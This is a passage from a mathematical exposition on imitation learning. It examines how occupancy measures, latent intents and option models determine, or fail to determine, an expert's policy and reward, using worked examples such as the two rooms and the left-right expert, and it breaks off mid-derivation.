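At κ = 1, the return is either 0 or 10, and at κ = 0 it is always within 0.27 of 5, so an investor would regard these as different strategies. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the general point that matching ρ reproduces the expert's average performance but does not account for the expert's attitude to risk.

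They also prove that the gap, measured by the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions, can be large in very short tasks. In one three-step environment, every policy that uses just the state and the time step is at least 0.5 away from an expert with memory. In the left-right example, over three undiscounted steps, the expert with κ = 1 earns 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the coin-tosser that shares its ρ is 0.75 away.

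The typical gap was much smaller in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, which used 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, each with a random expert that had a memory. The average error of behavioural cloning with a memoryless policy was 0.099 with 20 demonstrations, 0.072 with 300 and 0.068 with 10,000. The theory predicts this plateau, since a memoryless policy cannot use its history however much data it is trained on. Returns in these environments can range from 0 to 5, so an error of 0.068 is small. But the memory of a randomly generated expert has no purpose, and its effects probably tend to cancel out. An expert who deliberately balances or concentrates risk could be much harder to match.

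Some objectives depend on what happens within a single run. Suppose an agent should take L and R equally often in each run of ten steps. The alternating policy always does so, the coin-tosser does so in 25% of runs, and the policy with κ = 1 never does. Averaged over many runs, all three take L and R equally often. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime* (2025) describes this as a general problem with objectives that are non-linear in the occupancy. A policy's score may then depend on how many trajectories the evaluator draws, and the standard formulation implicitly assumes infinitely many.

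Exploration is a practical case, because an explorer may have only one run to cover as many states as possible. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) shows that deterministic policies with memory are sufficient for this objective, while Markovian policies generally are not. However, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

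### Does the state record everything the task depends on?

These differences are irrelevant whenever the current state and action contain everything the task depends on, and only the average return counts. Two policies with the same ρ are then equally good at maximising a reward r(s,a), even if they collect it in a different order.

But suppose L and R are the arms in which a nurse gives a daily injection. The nurse alternates arms so that each can recover, and the recorded state contains only the patient's current readings, which don't change. An imitator that matches ρ exactly may still choose the arm by coin toss each day. Over ten injections, it would then have a 99.8% chance of using the same arm twice in a row at least once, which the nurse never does. The guarantee about returns doesn't cover the nurse's rule, which depends on the previous action.

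Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify a task, several of which can express requirements that no reward on single transitions can. For example, linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until", can express the nurse's rule directly. A reward machine has internal states that change during the run and determine the current reward. Two states, one for each arm, would be enough to record which arm received the last injection.

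Subramani and colleagues compare only policies without memory. For those policies, ρ determines even the probability of a forbidden sequence. The nurse and the coin-tosser show that this is no longer true when policies with memory are included.

If the state includes the missing information, here the previous action, the left-right policies all become Markovian and their occupancy measures differ. At γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, and the states "last was L" and "last was R" have weight 0.45 each. Repeating L has weight 0.45κ, which is 0, 0.225 or 0.45 for the three policies, so dividing by 0.45 recovers κ.

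Including the whole history in the state would make every policy Markovian, but no state would occur twice in the same run. With two actions, there are about a thousand possible histories after just ten steps, and most would never appear in the demonstrations. A useful summary has to be much shorter than the history and still contain what matters for the task.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows the reward function, and prove that a policy that sees the state, the time step and the total reward collected so far can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly. They round the rewards to keep the number of possible totals manageable, which introduces a small, controllable error. In the simulations described above, the error of behavioural cloning with this running total fell from 0.081 with 20 demonstrations to 0.005 with 10,000.

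The larger state space slightly increased error when the experts were Markovian. With 20 demonstrations, ordinary cloning had an error of 0.085, compared with 0.102 for the version with the running total. In environments with 300 states and five actions, both versions still had errors of about 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations because the data covered too few situations.

Matching the return distribution doesn't necessarily recover the behaviour either. Suppose the alternating expert takes four actions, each L earns 1, and γ = 1, so the return is always 2. After two actions the running total is 1 whether the expert began with LR or RL. A learner that sees only the total and the time step can't tell which arm comes next, so it tosses a coin for the third action and takes the opposite one for the fourth. Its return is also always 2, but half of its runs are LRRL or RLLR, in which the nurse's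 patient gets two injections in a row in the same arm.

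## What latent intent means, and how averaging over it hides it

The left-right expert's behaviour cannot show whether its tendency to repeat itself, κ, comes from habit or from a hidden intent. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues treat a policy as a black box whose inner workings matter only if they affect its actions. Two policies that respond the same way to every history that can occur are indistinguishable.

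To an observer who can't see the intent, the expert usually appears to have memory. Its earlier actions are evidence of the intent, which also affects its later actions, so its next action depends on more than the current state. A learner that matches only ρ averages over the intents, just as it averages over histories.

### Three uses of the word

The simplest kind of intent is a code that stays the same for a whole demonstration. For example, someone might decide before leaving for work whether to drive or take the train, and stick to that decision. The expert draws the code x once with probability p(x) and then follows π(a|s,x) until the end. *InfoGAIL* (2017) uses a code like this to separate different people's demonstrations of the same task.

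Other intents can change along the way. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, give the example of a person clearing red, green and blue blocks off a table. An observer sees where the person's hand is, but not which block the person means to take next, and the person may switch targets halfway. Their formal description is a special case of the Agent Markov Model of Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*. At each step the expert adopts intent x with probability ζ(x|s,x⁻), where x⁻ is the previous intent, and then acts with probability π(a|s,x). A run of T steps, including the intents, has probability

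p₀(s_0) · Π_{t=0}^{T−1} ζ(x_t|s_t,x_{t−1}) π(a_t|s_t,x_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

The first step has no previous intent, so Seo and Unhelkar write # in its place, a notation they take from *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing and colleagues, 2021). The intent x does not appear in P. If it did, x would describe the environment as well as the expert.

A fixed code is the special case in which ζ never changes the intent after the first step. At the other extreme, ζ does not depend on x⁻, and the expert picks a new intent at every step. The expert is then Markovian, with π(a|s) = Σ_x ζ(x|s) π(a|s,x), and it is impossible to tell from its states and actions that it had intents.

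Hierarchical reinforcement learning has a similar model, the option. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard definition, which dates from 1999. An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. When one option stops, a high-level policy chooses the next. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) uses a one-step version, in which any option can start anywhere and the agent updates its option at every step. In the notation of the Agent Markov Model,

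ζ(x|s,x⁻) = β(s,x⁻) h(x|s) + (1 − β(s,x⁻)) · 1[x = x⁻],

where β(s,x⁻) is the probability that the old option stops, h(x|s) is the high-level policy, and 1[x = x⁻] equals 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise.

This form is slightly narrower than a general ζ, because the choice of a new option depends on the state and not on which option has just stopped. The learner also doesn't have to work out exactly when each option started and stopped, which may be impossible. Suppose a cook who is chopping continues with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise starts frying and never goes back. The chopping option might stop with probability 0.1 and always be followed by frying, or it might stop with probability 0.2 and be chosen again half the time. Even a complete record of the cook's intents would fit both descriptions.

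In inverse reinforcement learning, an intent is usually a goal, which researchers write as a reward r. Two people may cycle the same route every day, one to save the fare and the other to get fit. To connect a goal with behaviour we also need what Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model, a function f that turns a reward into a policy, π = f(r). They study the three most common ones:

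- An optimal expert takes only actions with the highest achievable expected return.
- A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with positive probability, and better actions exponentially more often.
- A causal-entropy expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, the same bonus that Ho and Ermon use.

The senses can overlap. In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017), a "latent intention" selects one of several skills, and the experts who demonstrated the skills each optimised a different reward.

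### How a population averages into one policy

Suppose the demonstrations come from experts with fixed codes, and let ρ_x be the occupancy measure of the experts with code x. At every step t,

P(s_t=s, a_t=a) = Σ_x p(x) P(s_t=s, a_t=a | x).

Multiplying by (1−γ)γ^t and summing over t gives

ρ_E(s,a) = Σ_x p(x) ρ_x(s,a).

The population's occupancy measure is the average of the occupancy measures for each kind of expert, weighted by how common that kind is. If experts choose their code after seeing the start state, this still holds, but each ρ_x has its own distribution of starting states.

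The policies don't average in the same way. Let w_x(s) = Σ_a ρ_x(s,a) be the weight that experts with code x give to state s. Dividing ρ_E(s,a) by the total weight of s gives the Markovian policy that reproduces ρ_E:

π̄(a|s) = Σ_x p(x) w_x(s) π(a|s,x) / Σ_x p(x) w_x(s).

An expert's weight in π̄ at a state depends on both p(x) and how much discounted time the expert spends there. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take the train. A driver on the station platform would turn round and leave, but drivers never go there, so they have no weight at that state and π̄ always boards the train. An equal average of the two policies would turn round half the time.

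Hausman and colleagues average with constant weights, π(a|s) = Σ_i p(i) π(a|s,i). This is exact if the expert draws a new intention at every step, as their formula for the probability of a trajectory implies. It is generally wrong for a population whose members each keep one intention. In the earlier example, where half the truck drivers always leave the depot and half always wait, the correct π̄ assigns leaving a probability of 0.4. The constant weights give 0.5, and a driver following that policy spends 20% of their discounted time on the road, compared with 17% for the population.

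Laroche and colleagues apply their theorem to a dataset whose episodes come from N different policies, such as successive versions of a learning program. A policy that picks one of the N at random at the start of each run has the same expected occupancy measure ρ as the dataset. So does a single Markovian policy, which means we cannot tell from ρ that the data came from N policies.

Giving the learner the code as an extra input isn't enough, because the learner can follow π̄ whatever the code is and still match ρ_E perfectly. *InfoGAIL* warns that plain adversarial imitation could ignore the code in this way, so it adds a second term to the objective.

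### Deterministic policies are the corners

To recover the intents, we have to find the proportions p(x) and the measures ρ_x that were averaged to produce ρ_E. How much these can vary and still average to ρ_E depends on the shape of the polytope that the occupancy measures form.

If a coin toss at the start of each run chooses between two policies, the resulting occupancy measure is an average of theirs, so the polytope is convex. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) states the same property for absorbing models. A corner of the polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points in it.

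Its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run average costs. The discounted case follows from the division formula.

Suppose a deterministic policy has occupancy measure ρ, and ρ is a weighted average of two occupancy measures, ρ₁ and ρ₂, both with positive weight. Since neither can be negative, ρ₁ and ρ₂ must both be 0 wherever ρ is 0. Their policies therefore visit only states that the deterministic policy visits, and take only the action that it takes there. All three policies then produce the same trajectories, so ρ₁ = ρ₂ = ρ, and ρ is a corner.

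Conversely, suppose a Markovian policy π randomises at a visited state i, where it takes action a with probability q between 0 and 1. Let π₁ always take a at i, let π₂ never take it there but keep the relative probabilities of the other actions, and let both agree with π everywhere else. Both still visit i, because an agent's choice at i can't affect whether it gets there the first time. Now mix ρ₁ and ρ₂ with weights α and 1−α. Away from i, dividing the mixture gives back π. At i, it gives a the probability

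αw₁(i) / (αw₁(i) + (1−α)w₂(i)),

which equals q if α = qw₂(i) / (qw₂(i) + (1−q)w₁(i)). With this α the division returns π at every state the mixture visits, so by the theorem of Syed and colleagues the mixture is the occupancy measure of π. The measures ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ, since only ρ₁ gives weight to taking a at i, so π is not at a corner.

We can therefore explain any ρ_E as a population of experts who never randomise, or as a single expert who does. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has up to 4^10 deterministic policies, or about a million, but the polytope has at most 30 dimensions (40 state-action pairs, minus one flow constraint per state). By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the polytope is a mixture of at most 31 corners, and often many different sets of corners work. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this kind of geometry, including the result that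 finite mixtures of deterministic policies are enough, to absorbing models.

Sometimes there is only one way to split the point. For example, hikers might reach a fork where the left path ends at a lake and the right path leads to a second fork, between a hut and a summit. The three routes correspond to the corners of a triangle. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners in exactly one way, so if each hiker has a fixed route, we can work out from ρ_E what share of them take each one.

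But suppose both branches of the first fork rejoin before the second. There are now four routes, but ρ_E still records only two proportions, one for each fork. If half the hikers turn left at each fork, every hiker might turn the same way at both forks, every hiker might turn opposite ways, or some might do each.

### The two rooms

The smallest example of this ambiguity that involves no paths is a building with two rooms. An expert can go left or right in each room, but the first room and every later room are chosen at random, with the two rooms equally likely whatever the expert does. Every policy therefore gives each room half the weight, and the occupancy measures of different policies can differ only in how each half is divided between left and right.

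In a hypothetical population A, half the experts always go left and half always go right. In a hypothetical population B, half go left in room 1 and right in room 2, and the other half do the reverse.

| | Room 1, left | Room 1, right | Room 2, left | Room 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Population A** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/4** |
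| Left in room 1, right in room 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right in room 1, left in room 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Population B** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/4** |

If we plot the probability of going left in room 1 against the probability of going left in room 2, the possible policies fill a square. The four kinds of expert are at the corners, and each population consists of the two kinds at opposite corners. The diagonals connecting these pairs cross at ρ_E, in the middle of the square.

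Even if we assume that there are exactly two kinds of expert, equally common and both deterministic, a learner could not tell A from B. Without these assumptions, the candidates would also include populations with all four kinds of expert, as well as a single expert who tosses a coin at every step. Neither more data nor a different discount factor would help.

The two populations have the same average return under every reward r(s,a), but their members can have very different returns. If going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0 and γ = 0.9, half of population A gets a return of 10 and half gets 0, while every member of population B has an expected return of 5.

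The difference also matters for predicting what an expert will do next, which is one of the main uses Seo and Unhelkar have in mind for learned intents. Suppose a robot sees someone go left in room 1. That person will also go left in room 2 if they belong to population A, but will go right if they belong to population B. A robot that has learned the wrong population will predict correctly while the person stays in room 1 and incorrectly once they move to room 2.

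Some methods discard the information needed to tell A from B, which is the record of which state-action pairs came from the same run. Hausman and colleagues trained theirs on shuffled pairs without this record, so it can estimate only ρ_E. Their objective also rewards intentions that are easy to infer from a single state-action pair, but this would not help in the two rooms. Each pair belongs to exactly one kind of expert in either population, so A and B both get the best possible score.

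The same ambiguity affects intents that change during a run. In the two rooms, the experts in A and B have the same intent dynamics, because their intents never change, but their policies π(a|s,x) differ. The left-right experts can all share one policy, which is to take the action that matches the current intent, and differ only in the persistence κ of that intent. So ρ(s,a) determines neither the policy nor the intent dynamics. Seo and Unhelkar, citing Jing and colleagues, give this as their reason for not matching ρ(s,a) alone. Unhelkar and Shah warn more generally that several models can explain observed behaviour equally well, and they use partial knowledge of the agent to narrow them down.

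### Why a known policy leaves the reward open

Even if we solved this problem and knew exactly what one expert would do in every state, we would still not know the expert's intent, in the sense of a goal.

Take someone who can be at home or at the gym, and who at each step either stays or goes to the other place. Let γ = 0.9. One possible reward is 1 for each step that begins at the gym and 0 for each step that begins at home, as if the person simply enjoys being there. We can make a second reward by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to every step from s to s', the kind of change that Kang describes, known as potential shaping. With Φ(gym) = 10 and Φ(home) = 0, we get:

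| Step | Enjoys the gym | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the gym | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the gym | 1 | 0 |
| Go home | 1 | −9 |

The new reward describes a person who gets nothing from being at the gym, but receives a prize of 9 for arriving and pays a fine of 9 for leaving. To see why both people behave in the same way, add up the shaping terms over a run:

Σ_t γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = −Φ(s_0).

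Every Φ after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. From home, the two rewards therefore give the same return on every run. For example, going to the gym and staying there gives the person who enjoys it a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and gives the other person a single reward of 9. From the gym, the other person's return is always 10 lower. The difference in return between any two choices from the same state is thus the same under both rewards, so an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy expert behaves the same way under both.

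Because the return is linear in ρ, a change to the reward doesn't affect choices if it adds the same amount to the return at every point in the polytope. Such a change is perpendicular to the polytope. Skalse and Abate use this to compare rewards by projecting each one onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ, which removes the perpendicular component.

They prove that Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy experts leave the same ambiguity, which goes beyond potential shaping only when the reward also depends on the next state. In that case, we can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose one person in the two rooms earns 1 for going left. Another earns 2 for going left if this leads to room 1, which it does half the time, and nothing if it leads to room 2. Both have an expected reward of 1 for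 going left, so if going right pays 0.5, both will prefer to go left.

Optimal experts reveal even less. Someone who always goes to the best of three cafés never shows which of the other two they prefer, whereas a Boltzmann-rational customer would go to the second-best more often than the worst. Skalse and Abate show that an optimal policy does not determine the ranking of the other policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

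Assuming a simpler form for the reward can help. Kang gives a condition under which rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to an added constant: only a constant Φ may produce a shaping term that is the same for every action in a state. The gym example meets this condition because shaping adds different amounts for staying and going unless Φ is the same at both places. A learner who assumes that the reward depends only on the place can therefore rule out the prize for arriving. The two-room example fails the condition because actions don't affect the next room, so every Φ produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. A learner therefore cannot tell from a person's behaviour there which room they like better.

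Much of this ambiguity is harmless for imitation. Skalse and Abate remark that an imitator doesn't need to know the expert's true intentions as long as the inferred ones help it to imitate. If the expert really is Boltzmann-rational or a causal-entropy maximiser, any reward that fits its policy ranks all policies correctly in that environment. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the reward in a different environment.

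If room 1 closes and every step leads to room 2, the person who gets a reward of 1 for going left will keep going left. The person who was hoping for room 1 now gets no reward for going left and will go right. Changing the discount factor can also make two people who behaved alike act differently. If the gym reward is shaped with Φ(gym) = −100 instead, the reward is −90 for going to the gym, 11 for each step spent staying there and 101 for going home. At γ = 0.9, the return from going and staying is still 9. At γ = 0.89, it is −1, so the person with this reward stays at home, while someone who just enjoys the gym would still go.

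Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, and, if actions affect the next state at all, after any change in the discount factor. Their measure of the distance between rewards runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. After such a change, rewards that fit the same observed policy can be as far as 1 apart. This is a worst case that allows shaping terms as contrived as a reward of 101 for going home. A learner could do much better if it had good reason, from a source other than the policy, to rule these terms out.

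Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that seeing the same expert in several environments also reduces the ambiguity. For instance, a learner who watched both people before and after room 1 closed would know which of them had been hoping to get there.

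## Occupancy measures that include the intent

The left-right experts share one ρ(s,a), and so do the two populations in the two rooms, because that table has no entry for the intent. To remove this ambiguity, Jing and colleagues proposed a larger table that also counts the current option and the previous one. In terms of intents, the intent-extended occupancy measure is

ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t=s, a_t=a, x_t=x, x_{t−1}=x⁻),

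where x⁻ takes the placeholder value # at the first step. Jing and colleagues leave out the factor 1−γ, which cancels in every division below.

Summing the extended measure over x and x⁻ gives ρ(s,a). A learner that matches the extended measure therefore also matches ρ(s,a), and earns the expert's return under every reward r(s,a). By their theorem, only one agent model (π, ζ) has a given extended measure, so the learner also recovers the expert's model.

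### Deriving the theorem

The proof reuses the theorem for Markovian policies and changes only what counts as a state and an action. Let the state be the pair (s,x⁻), which is everything the expert's decision depends on, and let the action be the pair (a,x), which is everything the expert then chooses. An agent model becomes an ordinary Markovian policy for this enlarged problem:

π̃(a,x|s,x⁻) = ζ(x|s,x⁻) π(a|s,x).

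The enlarged problem is a Markov decision process. It starts in (s,#) with probability p₀(s). From (s,x⁻), the combined action (a,x) leads to (s',x) with probability P(s'|s,a). The next state includes x because the current intent becomes the previous intent one step later. The transition probability does not depend on x or x⁻ because, by definition, an intent does not affect how the environment responds.

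The flow constraints now say, for every s and x⁻,

Σ_{a,x} ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) = (1−γ) p₀(s) · 1[x⁻=#] + γ Σ_{s',a',y} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a',x⁻,y).

Weight on (s,x⁻) comes either from the start or from a step at which x⁻ was the current intent and y the one before it. The theorem of Syed and colleagues then gives the combined policy by division:

π̃(a,x|s,x⁻) = ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) / Σ_{a',x'} ρ(s,a',x',x⁻).

We still have to split π̃ into its two parts. The action probabilities π(a|s,x) add up to 1, so summing π̃ over actions leaves the intent dynamics:

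ζ(x|s,x⁻) = Σ_a ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) / Σ_{a,x} ρ(s,a,x,x⁻).

For the policy, let w(s,x⁻) be the total weight of the pair (s,x⁻). Then ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) = w(s,x⁻) ζ(x|s,x⁻) π(a|s,x). Only the first two factors involve x⁻, so summing over x⁻ leaves π(a|s,x) times the total weight of s and x together. Dividing by that weight gives

π(a|s,x) = Σ_{x⁻} ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) / Σ_{a,x⁻} ρ(s,a,x,x⁻).

The formulas return ζ without separate rules for ending one option and choosing the next. To obtain those rules, Jing and colleagues assume that every switch leads to a different option. This resolves the earlier example of the cook who goes on chopping with probability 0.9, because the chopping option must then end with probability 0.1. Read literally, the assumption is strict, because the choice of a new option in their model depends only on the state. At a state where either of two options might stop, the cook could therefore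 never choose either of them. The one-to-one theorem does not need this assumption and holds for any ζ.

### The left-right expert with its intent included

Let the left-right expert's intent be the side it chooses, so it always goes left with intent L and right with intent R. As before, at γ = 0.9 the first step has weight 0.1, and the later steps have weight 0.45 for each previous side. Half of the first step's weight, 0.05, goes to intent L. With κ = 0.8, the steps where the expert keeps intent L have weight 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the steps where it changes from R to L have weight 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09.

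| | κ = 0 | κ = 1/2 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent L at the first step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Intent L after L | 0 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Intent L after R | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Total for L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "L after L" divided by 0.45 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8 |

A learner that compares only ρ(s,a) uses only the row of totals, which is the same for all three experts. The extended measure keeps the rows above the totals, so κ can be recovered as 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. The same division at the first step gives 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which matches the fair coin toss each expert starts with.

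This example is easy because the action reveals the intent. Adding the previous action to the state also recovered κ, without any reference to intents. Including the intent matters more in the two-room example. If the table records which kind of expert made each choice, the experts who go left in room 1 have weight 1/4 on going left in room 2 in population A and weight 0 in population B. The extended measure therefore distinguishes the two populations, but it doesn't identify the goal that leads anyone to go left, because even a fully known policy doesn't determine the reward.

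### Splitting the table in two

An extended occupancy measure has an entry for every combination of state s, action a, current intent x and previous intent x⁻. A learner can match two smaller tables instead. The first, ρ(s,a,x), leaves out the previous intent, and the second, ρ(s,x,x⁻), leaves out the action. Seo and Unhelkar (2024) show that these are enough, because two agent models agree on both tables exactly when they agree on the full measure.

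One direction is immediate, because summing the full table over x⁻ or over a gives the smaller ones. For the other direction, each small table determines one half of the agent model:

π(a|s,x) = ρ(s,a,x) / Σ_a ρ(s,a,x), and ζ(x|s,x⁻) = ρ(s,x,x⁻) / Σ_x ρ(s,x,x⁻).

Seo and Unhelkar conclude that both models have the same π and the same ζ, and hence the same full table. Their proof cancels ρ(s,x) and ρ(s,x⁻) without considering that they might be zero. We can avoid this gap by writing the full table directly as

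ρ(s,a,x,x⁻) = ρ(s,a,x) ρ(s,x,x⁻) / ρ(s,x),

and setting it to 0 wherever ρ(s,x) is 0.

Neither small table, ρ(s,a,x) or ρ(s,x,x⁻), is enough alone. In the left-right example, ρ(s,a,x) puts 0.5 on going left with intent L and 0.5 on going right with intent R, whatever κ is. The second table gives κ but not the policy, because an expert who always goes right with intent L and left with intent R would have the same ρ(s,x,x⁻). When Jing and colleagues dropped the previous option from the comparison, their learner's reward on a simulated walking robot fell, which fits this analysis, although the drop could have other causes.

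One displayed definition in the preprint of the 2024 paper gives the second table as ρ(s,a,x⁻) instead of ρ(s,x,x⁻), a misprint that could mislead someone implementing the method. The proposition and its proof use the correct table, so the result is unaffected. With the misprinted table, the proposition would be false. Suppose an expert has two intents but tosses a fair coin for its action under either of them. Then ρ(s,a,x) is 1/4 in every entry and ρ(s,a,x⁻) is 0.225 for each action after each intent, however persistent the intents are.

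### Teams whose members see only part of the situation

The proofs in both papers assume that the expert sees the whole state. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) drops this assumption and allows several experts at once. In its example, a team works at two conveyor belts, and each member sees only the immediate surroundings and has to decide which belt to attend to. Two members may end up at the same belt because neither knew where the other was going.

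Member i has an observation o_i instead of the state s, and its intent is a subtask x_i. It picks a subtask with probability ζ_i(x_i|o_i,x_i⁻) and an action with probability π_i(a_i|o_i,x_i). The extended measure ρ_i(o_i,a_i,x_i,x_i⁻) covers only this member's observations, actions and subtasks, and the formulas for ζ_i and π_i are the same as before with o_i in place of s. By the theorem, only one model of member i has the measure ρ_i, given the task and the other members' models.

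The proof averages over the hidden state and the teammates' actions to obtain transition probabilities from one observation to the next. That average depends partly on member i's own behavior. For instance, what a worker can infer about the far belt from an empty near one depends on how the worker got there. The averaged transitions are therefore not a fixed environment of the kind that Syed and colleagues assume, and the proof as written does not address this difference. Uniqueness still holds because member i chooses its subtask from o_i and x_i⁻ alone, and its action from o_i and x_i alone. Dividing ρ_i therefore recovers its model at every observation it visits, regardless of what produced those observations.

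The measure ρ_i also depends on the other members. Suppose a worker always joins belt 1 if it looks unattended. The worker finds it unattended about half the time if their partner divides the time equally between the belts, and always if the partner never leaves belt 2. The two measures differ even though the worker follows the same rule. A learner with a perfect model of one member can therefore fail to match that member's measure if its models of the others are wrong. If the measures of all members match, each member's model is correct at the observations that member visits, and the behaviour of the whole team is also correct.

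### When the expert doesn't fit the model

All of these results assume a known, finite set of intents, which Seo and Unhelkar call the key limitation of their 2024 method. Finiteness is the less serious restriction, because with a continuous intent, integrals replace the sums and the division still determines π and ζ except where the total weight is zero. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) uses continuous intentions, which generally performed better in its tests than a discrete set, but better performance is little evidence that the learned intentions match anything in the expert.

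Not knowing which intents exist is a bigger problem. If we give the left-right learner a single intent, the extended measure contains no more information than ρ(s,a), and the learner goes back to choosing left or right at random. If we give it too many intents, the measure can distinguish models that behave identically. For example, we could split L into two copies, L₁ and L₂, that both mean "go left", and let the expert switch between them in any way. Each way of switching gives a different table with its own unique agent model, but the expert's behavior stays the same. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) add that people may find real subtasks hard to list in advance or to represent as single numbers.

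The theorem also assumes that the expert's intents have only one step of memory. Suppose an expert holds each side for exactly two steps, producing LLRRLL… or RRLLRR… depending on an initial coin toss. Its intent then depends on how long it has held the current side. At γ = 0.9, the steps that repeat the previous side have a total weight of 0.474 and the steps that change it have 0.426, so the probability of keeping the side is 0.474/0.9 = 0.53. The agent model with this probability has exactly the same extended measure as the expert, but 28% of its runs on one side last three steps or more, which never happens with the expert.

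The problem that memory causes for ρ(s,a) also arises for the larger table that includes the intent. We can address it in a similar way, by defining finer intents such as "first step of L" and "second step of L", but then there are more intents to learn.

An intent can last for a varying number of steps without causing a problem in itself. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) describes ordinary options as semi-Markov, because one choice of option can govern any number of later steps. If the chance of stopping depends only on the current state and option, deciding at every step whether to stop reproduces those durations exactly, but the table must then count steps. A table that counts only the moments when someone chooses a new activity measures visits, not time. According to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*,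 such a table represents time spent only if it is weighted by duration or the occupancy measure is itself semi-Markov.

### Actions that depend on more than the current intent

The formula for π assumes that, given the state and the current intent, the action does not depend on the previous intent. Jing and colleagues state their theorem for every table that satisfies the extended flow constraints, but it does not hold for all of them. Each such table belongs to exactly one combined policy π̃(a,x|s,x⁻), but that policy may not be a product of ζ and π. With one state, two actions and two intents, a combined policy has nine free numbers (three for each of the two previous intents and three for #), while an agent model has only five.

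A waiter decides by coin toss at every step which of two tables to serve next, and he glances at his notepad exactly when he changes his mind. At γ = 0.9, changes of mind have a total weight of 0.45, and so do the glances. The formulas give an agent model in which the waiter changes his mind half the time and glances at his notepad on 45% of steps, whether or not he has changed his mind. In this model, glances that coincide with a change have a weight of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20 instead of 0.45, so the model does not reproduce the original occupancy measure.

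Pooling demonstrations can cause the same failure even when each expert satisfies the condition. Suppose half the waiters always keep their intent and never glance, and the other half always change it and always glance. An agent model can describe each kind separately. But in the pooled table, glances occur only when the intent changes, apart from the first step, and no single agent model produces that pattern. The set of tables that belong to agent models is therefore not convex, unlike the polytope of ordinary occupancy measures. A single model could describe both kinds of waiter only if the intent included which kind the waiter is.

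A learner that trains only the combined policy can end up with one that does not factor into π and ζ. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) say it is difficult to tell whether one rival method has learned a genuine two-level policy or only optimised the joint one. Learning π and ζ separately enforces the product form on the learner, but the expert's behaviour may not have that form.

### Intents the expert never has in a given state

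The division that recovers π(a|s,x) requires the expert to sometimes be in state s with current intent x, and the one that recovers ζ(x|s,x⁻) requires it to sometimes arrive in s with previous intent x⁻. Visiting s only with other intents is not enough. Half the commuters in the earlier example stand on the station platform every morning, but none of them intends to drive, so the demonstrations place no constraint on π(a|platform, drive). Jing and colleagues treat an exact match of occupancy measures as equivalent to equal policies, without making an exception for combinations of state and intent that the expert never reaches.

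As with unvisited states, the exception doesn't affect the learner's behaviour while it follows its own intents in the same environment. But one reason to learn an intent-conditioned policy is to set the intent by hand. If someone puts the learner on the platform and switches its intent to "drive", the expert's data don't constrain what it does there. Its behaviour depends on its initial settings and on how it generalises from other states.

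The number of cases to cover also grows. With 1,000 states and 4 intents, estimating π requires data on 4,000 pairs, and estimating ζ requires data on another 4,000, plus the starting states. Spreading the same demonstrations over more pairs leaves less weight on each, and dividing by a small weight magnifies errors.

### Who observes the expert's intents?

The strongest assumption is that the learner has the expert's extended measure. Jing and colleagues develop the matching step as if the data included the expert's options, then acknowledge that they usually do not. Seo and Unhelkar explain that sensors cannot readily measure what a person intends and that collecting data on intent takes considerable effort. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) treats options as latent variables because nobody observes them, and *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement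 Learning* describes demonstrations without skill labels as more accessible than those with them.

We can see what is missing by writing the expert's measure as a product:

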